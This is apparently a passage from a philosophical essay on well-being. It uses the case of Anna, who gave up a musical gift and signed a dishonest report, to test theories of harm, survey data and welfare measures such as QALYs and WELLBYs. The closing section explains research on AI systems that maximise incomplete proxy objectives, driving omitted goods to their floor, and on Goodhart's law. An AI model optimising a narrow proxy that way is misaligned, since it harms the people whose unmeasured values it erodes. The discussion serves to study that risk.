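The counterfactual account of harm, also called the comparative account, can count Anna's refusal as a harm whether or not she minds. It compares her life with the one she would have had as a composition student, but we need a separate theory of welfare to measure how good each life is. A hedonist would compare pleasures, and a list theorist might also count the music itself. The comparison also depends on what would have happened if she had accepted the place. Suppose Anna's actual life is worth 5, and accepting would have given her a one in four chance of a brilliant career and a life worth 12, a one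 in two chance of a modest career and a life worth 7, and a one in four chance of giving up in debt with a life worth 2. Accepting would have led to a life worth 7 on average, so refusing was a poor bet. But refusing made her better off by 3 if she would in fact have given up in debt, and worse off by 7 if she would have had the brilliant career. Nobody will ever know which outcome would have occurred, and there may be no fact about it.

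So Anna could have made a bad decision that benefited her, or a sensible one that harmed her. We can't tell which from her contentment at sixty, because it reflects only the life she had.

### Perfectionism and the problem of pain

Perfectionists believe that developing and exercising human capacities is good for us in itself. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Thomas Hurka developed it in 1993, though more as a theory of what is valuable in general than of well-being. The capacities usually include reasoning about what to believe and what to do, and some perfectionists add emotional, social and sensory ones. Kauppinen points out in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain* (2023) that the theory can explain why deprivation is bad even for people whose desires have adapted to it. On this view, it was bad for Rosa that she hardly used some of her abilities, whatever she wanted.

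Perfectionism less clearly supports the same verdict about Anna. She has reasoned, planned and dealt with colleagues for decades. If using general human capacities is what matters, she has used them, and composing would have been another way to do so. A perfectionist could reply that she would have used them far better as a composer, because her talent was for composing. That may be true, but it makes her loss a matter of degree.

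Perfectionists can also deny that the unused gift is bad for her in its own right. Gwen Bradford distinguishes between capacities, the activities that use them, and what those activities produce. Reasoning about what to believe can produce knowledge, which is good for us, or false belief, which is bad. Reasoning about what to do can produce achievement or failure. An unused capacity produces none of these results, good or bad.

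Kauppinen agrees that not using a capacity is usually just the absence of a good. In his example, an archer who shoots competently but misses because of a gust of wind has only missed out on a success. Someone who misses because he never learned to shoot has used his reason badly, and Kauppinen thinks this failure is a positive bad. Untroubled Anna resembles someone who never picked up a bow. If she had taken the place and produced dreadful work because she refused to learn harmony, her life would have contained a bad that it now lacks. This view seems a little hard on people who try, though Anna might also have gained something from the attempt.

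In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Guy Fletcher argues that perfectionism can't even explain why pain is bad for us. He observes that a toothache exercises our capacity to feel just as much as a pleasant massage does. If exercising that capacity is what makes the massage good, the toothache should be good too. Perfectionists might reply that our senses are not working properly when we are in pain. That fits phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, but an ordinary leg injury can feel exactly the same and be just as bad, even though the nerves are working properly.

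Bradford answers that almost everyone aims to feel good, so being in pain is a failure of practical reason. But infants feel pain and probably have no such aim. Kauppinen adds that removing a person's ability to reason while leaving her pain unchanged would not be a mercy. He suggests that an unpleasant experience itself gives us the aim of ending it, and that this aim is frustrated for as long as the experience lasts. His version covers infants, but we may still want pain to stop because it is bad, just as Nagel thought betrayal upsets us because it is bad.

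Even if Fletcher is right, developing a gift could still be good for people. He favours an objective list theory and says that list theorists and perfectionists can agree that all the same things are good and differ only over why. Someone persuaded by him could keep the development of one's abilities on the list and say that pain is bad simply because of how it feels. But she could no longer use a general theory of human nature to show that developing one's abilities is good. She would have to rely on her judgement about cases such as Anna's, which are the cases people disagree about.

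### Which unlived lives count

Everyone leaves a vast number of possible lives unlived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death says it would be silly to claim that a person is harmed by lacking Superman's power to leap over tall buildings. Nagel thought the most serious difficulty for his view was deciding how possible something must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, but if we were all certain to die in agony lasting six months, we wouldn't mind it any less because it was inevitable.

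In *Wasted Potential*, Masny (2022) argues that how good a life is for someone depends both on the well-being it contains and on how far they realised their potential. He defines a person's potential as the highest well-being they could have reached without a significant change to their own constitution. On his view, the gap between that and their actual well-being counts against their life. He uses this to explain why the life of Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century, seems both good and tragic. She had close relationships and important achievements, but the École Polytechnique excluded her because she was a woman, and her contemporaries regularly ignored her work.

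If Anna's well-being is 5 and the best life she could have had was worth 20, the gap is 15, and her life scores 5 − 15 = −10. A great many contented people have bad lives by this method. Masny accepts that a life with positive well-being may not be worth living if it wastes enough potential. For readers who find that too harsh, he also offers an alternative formula, well-being squared divided by potential. Anna then scores 25/20 = 1.25, and no amount of wasted potential could take her score below zero.

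Both formulas imply that it would have been better for Anna to be born without her gift if she was never going to use it. Masny accepts this too, and thinks it explains some of our reactions to news. The basketball player Michael Jordan still finds it maddening that he and his team might have won a seventh championship, and Masny thinks he would be glad to learn that he never could have. That is plausible, but similar news would give untroubled Anna no relief because, unlike Jordan, she doesn't mind what she missed.

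Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, objects with the example of Megan, who had a full and happy life before football existed. Nobody knew she could have been the greatest player of all time. Her twin, Twegan, had the same well-being but no such talent, and their friend Fregan had slightly more well-being than either.

| | Actual well-being | Highest possible | Masny's score |
|---|---|---|---|
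| Megan | 10 | 25 | −5 |
| Twegan | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Fregan | 12 | 20 | 4 |

Fletcher thinks it is reasonable to be indifferent between the twins' lives and to prefer Fregan's to both. He adds that on Masny's theory we could hardly ever know that someone's life had gone well, because we would first have to know the best life she could have had. He explains our mixed feelings about Germain more simply, by saying that her life went well but could have gone much better. We can say the same about Anna without lowering her score.

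Masny foresaw this reply and answered it with an example. A mother in a café says that her son Billy rarely leaves the house or talks to anyone, but is growing attached to his brother. His life sounds poor until we learn that he has a severe cognitive impairment and that this bond is probably about as good as it could be. Masny thinks we then judge Billy's life to be less bad for him. Perhaps we do, but we may only have changed what we hope for him.

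A less demanding theory would count only some unused gifts, and there are several ways to choose them.

**Gifts the person valued.** Counting only the gifts a person valued suits Germain, who loved mathematics. It would include Anna's music if she cared about it at thirty-five, but not Rosa's gift, because she never knew she had it. We could instead count what Rosa would have valued if she had known more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who remains a monk because he has no idea what it would be like to be a cook or a gardener. But a brilliant mathematician might know everything relevant and still want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. By this rule her mathematical gift would no longer matter, and some philosophers accept that.

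If potential means only the capacities typical of human beings, that explains why the brain injury was a disaster, why lacking Superman's powers is not, and why it was bad for Rosa to miss school. But exceptional talents are not typical, so neither Germain's nor Anna's would count.

One proposal is to count unfulfilled gifts as losses only when injustice or coercion blocked them. This would include Germain's talent, and Rosa's too if her poverty was unjust. It would exclude Anna's music, which nobody blocked, since her employer pressured her over the report and not over the course. But the proposal seems to confuse being wronged with being worse off. The contented infant would lose exactly as much if his injury came from a falling branch as he would if it came from an assault.

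One rule would count unfulfilled potential as a loss only when it was within easy reach. Anna's case fits, since she needed only to accept an offer. But Masny rejects the rule because Germain's society made greater success very hard for her, and Rosa's music was also further out of reach than Anna's. The rule perversely implies that the more obstacles people put in a woman's way, the less she loses.

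None of these rules gives a satisfactory answer in every case. Combining them would help with these examples but bring back the original problem, because Anna could also easily have taken evening classes in Finnish.

The problem is much less serious if an unused gift is only a missing good. Nobody needs to worry that her life lacks countless goods, because this only means that many better lives were possible. If Anna could have been a composer, a surgeon or a judge, and each life would have been better than her actual one by 3, she isn't worse off by 9, because she could have lived only one of them. A sharp line between gifts that count and gifts that don't matters only to someone who thinks that each wasted gift is a bad in its own right. Others can say how much better a life Anna missed, and that it was within easy reach, while the better life Megan missed was not.

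In *Midlife*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya gives another reason not to see every missed life as a misfortune. He argues that anyone with many things worth doing will inevitably miss out on some of them. We could avoid this only if the world had less to value, or if we were less able to appreciate it. If Anna's work was as worthwhile in its own way as composing, the music she never wrote may be no more than this ordinary kind of missing out, and the thought might console troubled Anna too. But it would be little comfort to Rosa, who missed out because she had so few choices. It also wouldn't account for Anna's whole loss if she gave up a much better life for a merely pleasant one, since she could have missed out on less.

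### What ordinary people think

Most of these arguments depend on what seems true about particular lives, so it helps to know whether other people agree. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, asked 1,253 people recruited online to read about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. Each person read one version and rated how well Richard's life had gone for him, from 1 ("not well at all") to 7 ("very well"). The versions differed in how happy he was, how successful he was, or whether he had the career he wanted. The table gives the average ratings.

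| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Having the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three made a difference, but happiness made by far the largest. The success rows are the most relevant to Anna, because in those stories Richard was always happy and didn't care about recognition. People still rated his life 1.3 points lower when he was a poor painter, or had little success in his other careers, than when he was famous. Many of them therefore seem to think that a contented person can miss out on something even if he doesn't mind. Some may have doubted that the unsuccessful Richard was happy, although they were repeatedly told that he was.

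In a second study, 1,128 people read about lives that were good in one way and bad in another. In a typical pair, Jenny was either a happy ballet teacher in a small town or a famous, miserable ballerina in Paris. Across such stories, participants gave happy people who had achieved little an average rating of 5.02, and successful but unhappy people 3.89. They rated happy people who hadn't got what they wanted even higher, at 5.57. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people think several things make a life go well, but that happiness matters most. They admit they can't be sure the happy Jenny was as happy as the famous Jenny was successful, so the comparison may not have been fair.

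In earlier experiments, Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron asked people about a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despise him, a case close to Nozick's example of the deceived children. People's ratings depended mostly on how the man felt, even after they learned of the deception. But they gave the deception more weight when judging whether he had a good or enviable life than when judging whether he was happy.

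Philosophers tend to disagree with the public. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 13% of philosophers accepted hedonism, 19% accepted a desire theory and 53% accepted an objective list theory. In the same survey, 77% said they wouldn't enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses an "expertise objection" to relying on surveys of the public, roughly that philosophers judge such cases better because they have had practice. The disagreement could also arise because people who dislike hedonism are more likely to become philosophers, or because philosophy courses teach students to dislike it.

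Surveys still matter to the argument. Someone who claims that nobody would want untroubled Anna's life for their child should expect many people to disagree, and a hedonist who says that a contented person has obviously lost nothing has to explain the success ratings. But a majority could be wrong about well-being, particularly if status quo bias or a habit of admiring famous people affects their answers.

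None of these stories was about a contented person who never used a rare gift. The poor painter used whatever talent he had, and the ballet teacher at least taught ballet. If people heard about Anna and rated her life 5 and the composer's 6, researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether people thought the unused gift was bad for her or only that she had missed something good. To apply Woodard's test, the researchers would also have to ask about an equally contented woman who never had the gift.

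## Whether health and life-satisfaction scores already capture these losses

Governments usually measure how well people's lives are going by asking them how healthy they themselves think they are, how satisfied they are with their lives or how they felt yesterday. They use the answers to compare ways of spending money. If Anna's answers already reflect the signature, her regret and her unused gift, nobody needs to measure those losses separately.

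### How the scores are built

Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a health score on which full health is 1 and death is 0. A treatment that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces one QALY, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. A treatment that gives someone an extra year in full health also produces one.

The health score often comes from a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which has one question on each of these:

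- mobility
- self-care, such as washing and dressing
- usual activities, such as work, study, housework, family or leisure
- pain or discomfort
- anxiety or depression

In the five-level version, people answer each question for today only, choosing from a range between no problems and extreme problems, which allows 3,125 combinations of answers. To score a combination, researchers ask members of the public to imagine living in that state. If someone says that ten years in it would be as good as eight years in full health, the state scores 0.8. States that people consider worse than death get negative scores.

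WELLBYs are simple to calculate. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. If a youth club makes four teenagers half a point more satisfied for three years, it produces six WELLBYs. UK Treasury guidance from 2021 values a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so officials can compare the youth club's benefits with those of a new bus route.

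Mood averages record only how people feel, not their judgements about their lives. Researchers may prompt people on their phones at random moments to rate their feelings, or ask them to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. They then average the ratings, giving longer episodes more weight. Of the three measures, mood averages are the closest to Bentham's hedonism.

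### Three versions of Anna

Composer Anna refused to sign the report, lost her job and took up the place on the composition course. At sixty she has written some music she is proud of, but she is short of money and has sore wrists. The table gives invented scores for her and the other two Annas, with mood on a scale from −5 to 5.

| | Health score | Life satisfaction | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|
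| Troubled Anna | 0.90 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Untroubled Anna | 1.00 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Composer Anna | 0.85 | 7 | 2.1 |

Untroubled Anna comes first on all three measures. Her health score is perfect because she has no problems on any of the five questions, and the music she never wrote can't lower it. Troubled Anna loses 0.10 for anxiety. Composer Anna comes last because her wrists hurt and make it harder to play the piano, which is one of her usual activities. If untroubled Anna had equally sore wrists, she might score higher than composer Anna because she doesn't play the piano.

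Untroubled Anna is also the most satisfied. If these ratings had held for the twenty-five years since she signed, she would have had 200 WELLBYs, compared with 175 for composer Anna and 150 for troubled Anna. At the Treasury's price, untroubled Anna's advantage over composer Anna would be worth £325,000 before discounting. By this measure, a careers adviser who had talked Anna out of music would seem to have helped her greatly.

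Each Anna's average mood depends on how she spends her day. Troubled Anna is awake for 18 hours, with a mood of 3 for 14 of them and −3 for four in the middle of the night. Untroubled Anna is awake for 16 hours, all at 3. Composer Anna spends six hours composing at 1, six hours teaching at 2 and four hours with friends at 4. Composing is the least pleasant part of her day, so her average would rise if she gave it up and taught more.

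These measures can still capture the harm the report did to other people. If it led to an accident, the victims' scores would fall, and a government that added up everyone's scores would count that loss. The scores also reflect troubled Anna's distress. They leave out whatever was bad for untroubled Anna about signing the report or giving up music, if anything was.

### The case for a narrow measure

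Supporters of life satisfaction can say that it covers everything that matters to the person. When troubled Anna rates her life, she can give her conscience, her regrets and her talent each as much weight as she likes. If she would have rated it 8 without the report and the music, her 6 already includes both losses. That would help explain why people with more life regrets tend to be less satisfied with their lives.

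On this view, untroubled Anna's 8 isn't a mistake either. She was free to count the music and gave it no weight. But people usually answer such questions within seconds, and "nowadays" directs their attention to the present. Untroubled Anna may have thought about her friends and her garden rather than a course she turned down twenty-five years ago. Her 8 doesn't show that she would consider the music unimportant if reminded of it.

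QALYs need a different defence, since few people would claim that five questions about health cover everything in a life. A health service has to choose between treatments such as hip replacements and cancer drugs, and it can reasonably do so without knowing what part music plays in patients' lives. This defence is weaker for a service that treats moral injury, because a patient's guilt affects her score only if it makes her anxious or depressed, keeps her from her usual activities or affects her physical health.

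A single number also makes comparison possible. If a policy raises life satisfaction but lowers people's sense of purpose, a minister with a separate figure for each still has to decide which matters more. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) observe that demand for a summary seems inevitable, so people often improvise weights when official statistics don't provide them. In an article for the IMF, the same economists criticise the UN's Human Development Index, which combines longevity, education and income, as arbitrary in what it includes and how much each part counts.

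Longer lists also risk double counting. Suppose a statistics office took troubled Anna's satisfaction rating of 6 and subtracted one point for regret and another for guilt. Her score would drop to 4, even though regret and guilt had already lowered her rating.

A final worry is paternalism, because someone has to decide which unused gifts go on the list, such as music but not diving. If an official lowered Anna's score from 8 to 6 because of her unused gift for music, though it didn't trouble her, he would be overruling her about her own life, and she could reasonably object. Benjamin and colleagues share this worry, and would rather rely on people's stated preferences than on the opinions of experts, including themselves.

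These are good reasons not to let officials write the list alone, but people might themselves want more than satisfaction. Researchers can find out by asking people what they would give up some satisfaction for.

### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being, as measured by questions about things like happiness. In one scenario, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep on work nights. The second paid $140,000 but required work at unusual hours.

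People usually chose the option they thought would make them happier. But sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. So someone might choose composer Anna's life for its purpose while expecting to be happier in an office.

People are often bad at predicting what will make them happy, but that doesn't explain these exceptions, because their choices went against their own predictions. They may still have chosen badly, for instance by giving too much weight to status. Or they may have wanted some things more than happiness, in which case a happiness score leaves out part of what they wanted.

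### A longer list, weighted by the public

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, which appeared in a journal in 2014, Benjamin and colleagues proposed an index that would include those other things without letting experts set the weights. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. The change in a person's welfare is then approximately a sum over all the aspects:

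change in welfare ≈ sum of (marginal utility of each aspect × change in its level)

The marginal utility of an aspect is how much a little more of it is worth to a person, judged by her own preferences. If she would accept a two-point fall in one aspect for a one-point rise in another, the second has twice the marginal utility of the first. A government would need one survey to measure how much of each aspect people have, and another to measure the marginal utilities, which serve as weights.

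The researchers tested the second kind of survey on 4,608 Americans, recruited online in December 2011. Respondents chose between two options that differed over the next four years in two to six randomly selected aspects. For example, one option might rate much higher on health and the other much higher on life satisfaction, with everything else the same. Some choices were personal, while others were votes on a policy that would affect everyone in the country.

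The table shows some of the weights. A weight of 0.40 means that people's answers moved on average by 40% of the answer scale when an aspect went from being much higher in one option to much higher in the other. The ranks are out of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of choice.

| Aspect | Personal weight | Rank | Policy weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
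| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 | 0.35 | 2 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 | 0.18 | 53 |
| Being the person you want to be | 0.28 | 22 | 0.17 | 62 |
| Your ability to fulfil your potential | 0.25 | 43 | 0.21 | 28 |
| Your ability to use your imagination and be creative | 0.17 | 84 | 0.16 | 66 |
| Absence of regret about your life | 0.14 | 91 | 0.02 | 105 |
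| Absence of shame and guilt | 0.07 | 104 | 0.00 | 107 |

People gave being moral a much higher weight than being free of guilt. If they judged Anna's life the same way, they would care more about whether she had acted honestly than about whether the report kept her awake. Respondents also ranked life satisfaction below being moral, although they were supposed to treat everything not listed as equal. This suggests that many would give up some satisfaction to live by their values.

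The researchers suspect that guilt had a low weight because negative wording makes an aspect harder to think about. But "the absence of stress in your life" was worded almost the same way and had a weight of 0.25, more than three times as much. Perhaps people assumed that someone without shame or guilt would be shameless, or they may think of guilt as useful. Either explanation would fit Brady's claim that remorse can be a virtue better than it fits the view that regret is only a pain.

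Potential ranked in the middle, but its weight was not far below that of life satisfaction, and in policy choices it was slightly higher. However, the item was about being able to fulfil one's potential, not about fulfilling it. Untroubled Anna had that ability at thirty-five, when she had an offer. Someone who values the freedom to develop a gift can consistently think that Anna lost nothing by declining.

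### The weighted index applied to Anna

Suppose we use a few of these weights to compare untroubled Anna's life with composer Anna's, rating each aspect from 0 to 10. The changes below are invented. In one column, each Anna rates herself. In the other, a well-informed observer rates how moral each Anna is and how far she has fulfilled her potential.

| Aspect | Weight | Change, own ratings | Change, observer's ratings |
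|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | −1 | −1 |
| Being moral and living by her values | 0.40 | +1 | +4 |
| Fulfilling her potential | 0.25 | −1 | +4 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | −3 | −3 |
| Weighted total | | −1.18 | +1.27 |

Both columns use the same weights, but composer Anna's life comes out worse in one and better in the other. Untroubled Anna never thinks about the report, so her rating of her own morality is nearly as high as composer Anna's. She also thinks she has done well with her abilities, while composer Anna knows exactly which of her pieces failed. Leaving out life satisfaction, in case it overlaps with the other aspects, would change the totals to −0.87 and +1.58 but wouldn't reverse either result.

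So a longer list doesn't by itself reveal losses that people haven't noticed. It lets them say how much morality and talent matter to them, but they still have to report how much they have of each. Benjamin and colleagues allow for objective measures of some aspects, such as a doctor's test of someone's health. But an official test of how far Anna had fulfilled her musical potential would bring back the worry about paternalism.

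The observer's positive total is also inconclusive, because the index is accurate only for small changes. Economists usually assume that people prefer a balance of goods to a great deal of one and little of another. Under that assumption, if the index falls from its value for the starting life, the person is worse off by her own preferences, however large the change. If it rises after a large change, she could be better off, worse off or no different. The starting life here is untroubled Anna's, so her own ratings imply that she would be worse off as a composer, while the observer's ratings leave the question open.

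### The 2025 study

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, made the choices more precise. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate 126 aspects of their lives over the past year on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents then chose between small changes from their own ratings, such as a rise from 58 to 62 in one aspect or a rise of 2 points in another. Someone who prefers 2 more points in one aspect to 4 more in another must value each point of the first at least twice as much.

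The first version of the paper reported over a million choices by 3,358 people, but the main estimates came from 574,282 choices by 896 people who had answered questions about all 126 aspects. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues report only the smaller sample and describe the data as over half a million choices.

Family, money and health ranked highest. For parents, a one-point gain in their children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a one-point gain in the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth about twice the average. Benjamin and colleagues still call happiness, life satisfaction and meaning important, but a government that tracked only life satisfaction would be tracking something most people would readily trade for their family's health.

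Morality did much worse than in the earlier study. "You doing your duty" ranked 103rd out of 126, and "You feeling generous" ranked 107th. The researchers also used software to group the aspects by meaning, and morality and growth each had their own group. Both groups appear in the lower half of a chart in Benjamin and colleagues' conference slides, with family at the top.

The two studies may disagree less than the ranks suggest. Living by one's own values is different from doing one's duty, which may sound like obeying other people. The 2025 study also measured how much people valued a small increase over what they already had. Someone who rates herself 90 for honesty may see little point in reaching 92 but could still think falling to 40 would be terrible. When Anna's employer asked her to sign the report, she faced something closer to that larger fall, so a weight based on small changes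 may be a poor measure of how bad it was for her.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked why people have different amounts of each aspect. If the people who have the least of something place the highest value on getting more, it is probably hard for them to get. If people who have little of it also value it little, the researchers attribute the difference mainly to taste. By this reasoning, taste would seem to explain the lack of music in the lives of both untroubled Anna and Rosa, the gifted cannery worker. That may be right for Anna, but it is doubtful for Rosa, whose preferences may have adapted to poverty.

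### How far to trust the weights

Neither sample represents the United States. People in the first study were more likely than the general population to be married and college-educated. The researchers also excluded anyone who finished in under eight minutes, because the fastest answers had little in common with everyone else's. The 896 people in the second study had to take repeated surveys, so they were presumably more patient than most people.

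Averages can also hide disagreement. In the first study's policy choices, women gave the most weight to "people being good, moral people", which ranked 35th among men. Women and men might want different indexes, and Benjamin and colleagues advise governments not to pool everyone's answers the way their own study did. In the second study, differences were much greater within demographic groups than between them, so separate weights for men and women would still hide much of the disagreement.

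The choices were hypothetical too. If Anna had taken the survey a week before she signed, she would probably have chosen honesty over job security, the opposite of what she then did. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some people answered according to the preferences they would like to have, because social status and power over others had negative weights. They suggest that these more considered preferences may be a better guide to welfare. That seems plausible for Anna, who signed under pressure, but people may also just want to look good.

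In the 2025 study, Benjamin and colleagues asked which aspects people would downplay wanting to avoid looking bad. The answers explained about 15% of the variation in the weights, and adjusting for them barely changed the overall order. Duty and generosity also ranked low, which is some evidence against a general tendency to give virtuous answers.

People may also use the rating scales differently. Composer Anna might reserve 10 for Mozart and give herself 7 for a life that untroubled Anna would rate 9. The 2025 study checked a related worry, that a point might mean more for some aspects than for others. The aspects stayed in nearly the same order when it measured changes relative to the spread of people's ratings instead of in points. This supports the order, but it doesn't show that composer Anna's 7 is a worse life than untroubled Anna's 8.

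Double counting is easier to test for. Suppose people value a small rise in life satisfaction as much as 3 points of health, and a small rise in the feeling that their activities are worthwhile as much as 2 points. If they value both rises together at only 4 points, the two aspects overlap, and an index that added them would count one point twice. Benjamin and colleagues proposed this test, though they had not yet worked out exactly how to word the questions. In their IMF article, they say that a real index should have fewer aspects and avoid or correct for such overlaps.

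The hardest problem is that people can want things that aren't good for them. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) propose a model in which people overestimate how much satisfaction a higher income will bring, and so give income too much importance when they choose. If something like this is true, weights based on people's choices would overstate how much money improves their lives.

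People can also want something for other people's sake. A father who would give up almost anything for his daughter's health may be thinking only of her. If Parfit's Success Theory is right, her health may also be part of how well his own life goes, but his choice doesn't settle that. Similarly, Anna might wish she had refused to sign because the report put people in danger, not because signing was bad for her. The high weight for morality in the first study shows that people want to be good, which even a hedonist can accept.

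The 2025 study tried to separate some of these motives. For questions about public matters such as pollution or crime, respondents had to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets (Benjamin and colleagues, 2026). Both planets would exist whatever they chose, so they could ignore everyone else and pick the better place to live. This removes concern for strangers as a motive, but not a parent's concern for a child. It would also be hard to design a similar question about Anna's conscience.

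### Following people's own values

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius addressed this problem more directly in 2015. They argued that when governments try to improve people's well-being, they should normally follow people's own values about what makes their lives go well. Even someone who believes in an objective list can accept this as a policy. Haybron and Tiberius also distinguished these values from preferences in general. Anna might value honesty because other people depend on it, because she thinks an honest life is better for her, or for both reasons. Only the second reason is about her welfare.

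A survey could apply this by asking people which option would make their own lives go better, instead of which they would choose. Troubled Anna might then give a good deal of weight to honesty and music, even if she wouldn't want a drug that raised her satisfaction by making her forget both. If composer Anna thinks that writing music makes her life better, her 7 for satisfaction would no longer be enough to determine how her life compares with an easier one.

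If someone reminds untroubled Anna of the report and the course, she may say that honesty and using one's gifts matter to how well a life goes, and that she had never applied this to her own. A government that followed her values would then have a reason to count both losses without overruling her. Or she may think it over and say that she wanted a quiet life with her friends, and that signing was wrong but not a misfortune for her. On Haybron and Tiberius's approach, the government should then normally accept her answer, even if officials think she missed a great deal.

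## What happens when an incomplete measure of welfare becomes the goal

Suppose a ministry publishes a town's average life satisfaction each year, and the figure hardly reflects unused talent. Publishing it doesn't affect the town's music school. But if the ministry orders the council to raise the figure, the council may close the school and spend the money on free parking. Most people will never think about the lessons they didn't have, so the average goes up. The figure omits the same things as before, but the council now has a reason to spend less on them.

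In practice, a councillor who likes music will probably object. People who work towards a target usually care about other things too, and can ignore the target when it seems silly. A computer system that pursues a written objective may have nothing else to restrain it, so much of the theory of incomplete goals comes from research on artificial intelligence.

### How a goal can drive down what it omits

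Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when pursuing an incomplete goal leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Their model has three parts:

- A person values several goods, and more of each is better for her.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good has a floor below which it can't fall.
- She gives a machine a proxy objective that mentions only some of the goods. The machine then changes the world, step by step, to score as high as it can.

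"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. This would happen to music or honesty even if the objective didn't penalize them. The proof is short. Suppose a missing good were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the objective. That would raise its score, so the world couldn't have settled yet.

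The harm of ending up at the floor depends on how much the goods the measure omits matter and how low the floor is, and it needn't be disastrous. Suppose a system has 12 hours of help a week to divide among a person's comfort, her integrity (for instance, time to check reports before she signs them) and the development of her abilities. Her welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra hour spent on one good adds less than the hour before.

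| What the goal counts | Comfort | Integrity | Development | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three goods | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Comfort and integrity | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Comfort only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

If the system switches from counting all three goods to counting only comfort, comfort's contribution rises from 2 to 3.5. Measuring only comfort would show a large improvement, even though the person's welfare had fallen from 6 to 3.5.

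With square roots the damage is limited, because a good at zero contributes nothing, but with logarithms it is unlimited, because the logarithm of a number falls without end as the number approaches zero. The next table shows what happens as a system that counts comfort and integrity moves more and more from development to those two, in equal shares.

| Hours left for development | Welfare with square roots | Welfare with logarithms |
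|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.69 | 3.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | −1.02 |
| 0.000001 | 4.90 | −10.23 |

Logarithms suit goods like food, without which the others are hardly any use, but are less suited to Anna's music. If Sumner is right that missing goods alone can't make a life bad, an unused gift is more like the square-root case. Integrity is harder to place, because acting against one's conscience may be bad in itself.

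Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is, roughly, that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when each extra unit of a good adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. The second is that at least one good left out of the goal can fall far enough. If both hold, pursuing any incomplete goal for long enough lowers the person's welfare without limit, however carefully she chose which goods to include.

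Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with an invented website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The site's overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so each extra point of a good uses up more of that limit than the last. The total is highest, at 20, when each good is at 5. But revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. If the other two goods fall to zero, those two reach about 7.1 each and the total is only 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, the site's value rose at first, then levelled off and fell, so early results would have encouraged the designers to continue.

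### When an incomplete goal does little harm

The result depends on goods competing for resources, but sometimes they support each other. Suppose guilt would ruin all of Anna's comfort if she had fewer than 3 hours for integrity. A system that counted only comfort would then give 9 hours to comfort and 3 to integrity, and her welfare would be 4.7 instead of 3.5. Troubled Anna is a little like this, because she loses sleep over signing the report. Maximizing comfort wouldn't protect the integrity of untroubled Anna or Hume's sensible knave, because neither loses sleep.

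An incomplete goal can also be an improvement if people start out badly off. Imagine that each of the three goods gets 2 hours and the other 6 go to waste, so welfare is 4.2. A system that counts comfort and integrity might begin with the wasted hours, which would raise both goods to 5 and welfare to 5.9. If it then took the 2 hours from development as well, welfare would fall to 4.9. That is still better than at the start, but the system should have stopped earlier. (With logarithms, the final stage would be a catastrophe.)

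A measure that leaves nothing out can still fail because it contains errors. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes several outcomes. In the strong case, pursuing the measure eventually drives the real goal to its minimum. In the benign case, the measure stops being informative at the top of the scale, but the real goal keeps rising.

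*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends largely on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. Imagine a council that tests a thousand schemes and adopts the one with the highest satisfaction score. If a few schemes are wonderful and the survey is never far wrong, the winner is probably wonderful. If most schemes are about equally good, but a few get people to give top scores without improving their lives, the winner is probably one of those few, and testing more schemes would only make the council better at finding survey errors.

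### Adding regret or potential to the goal

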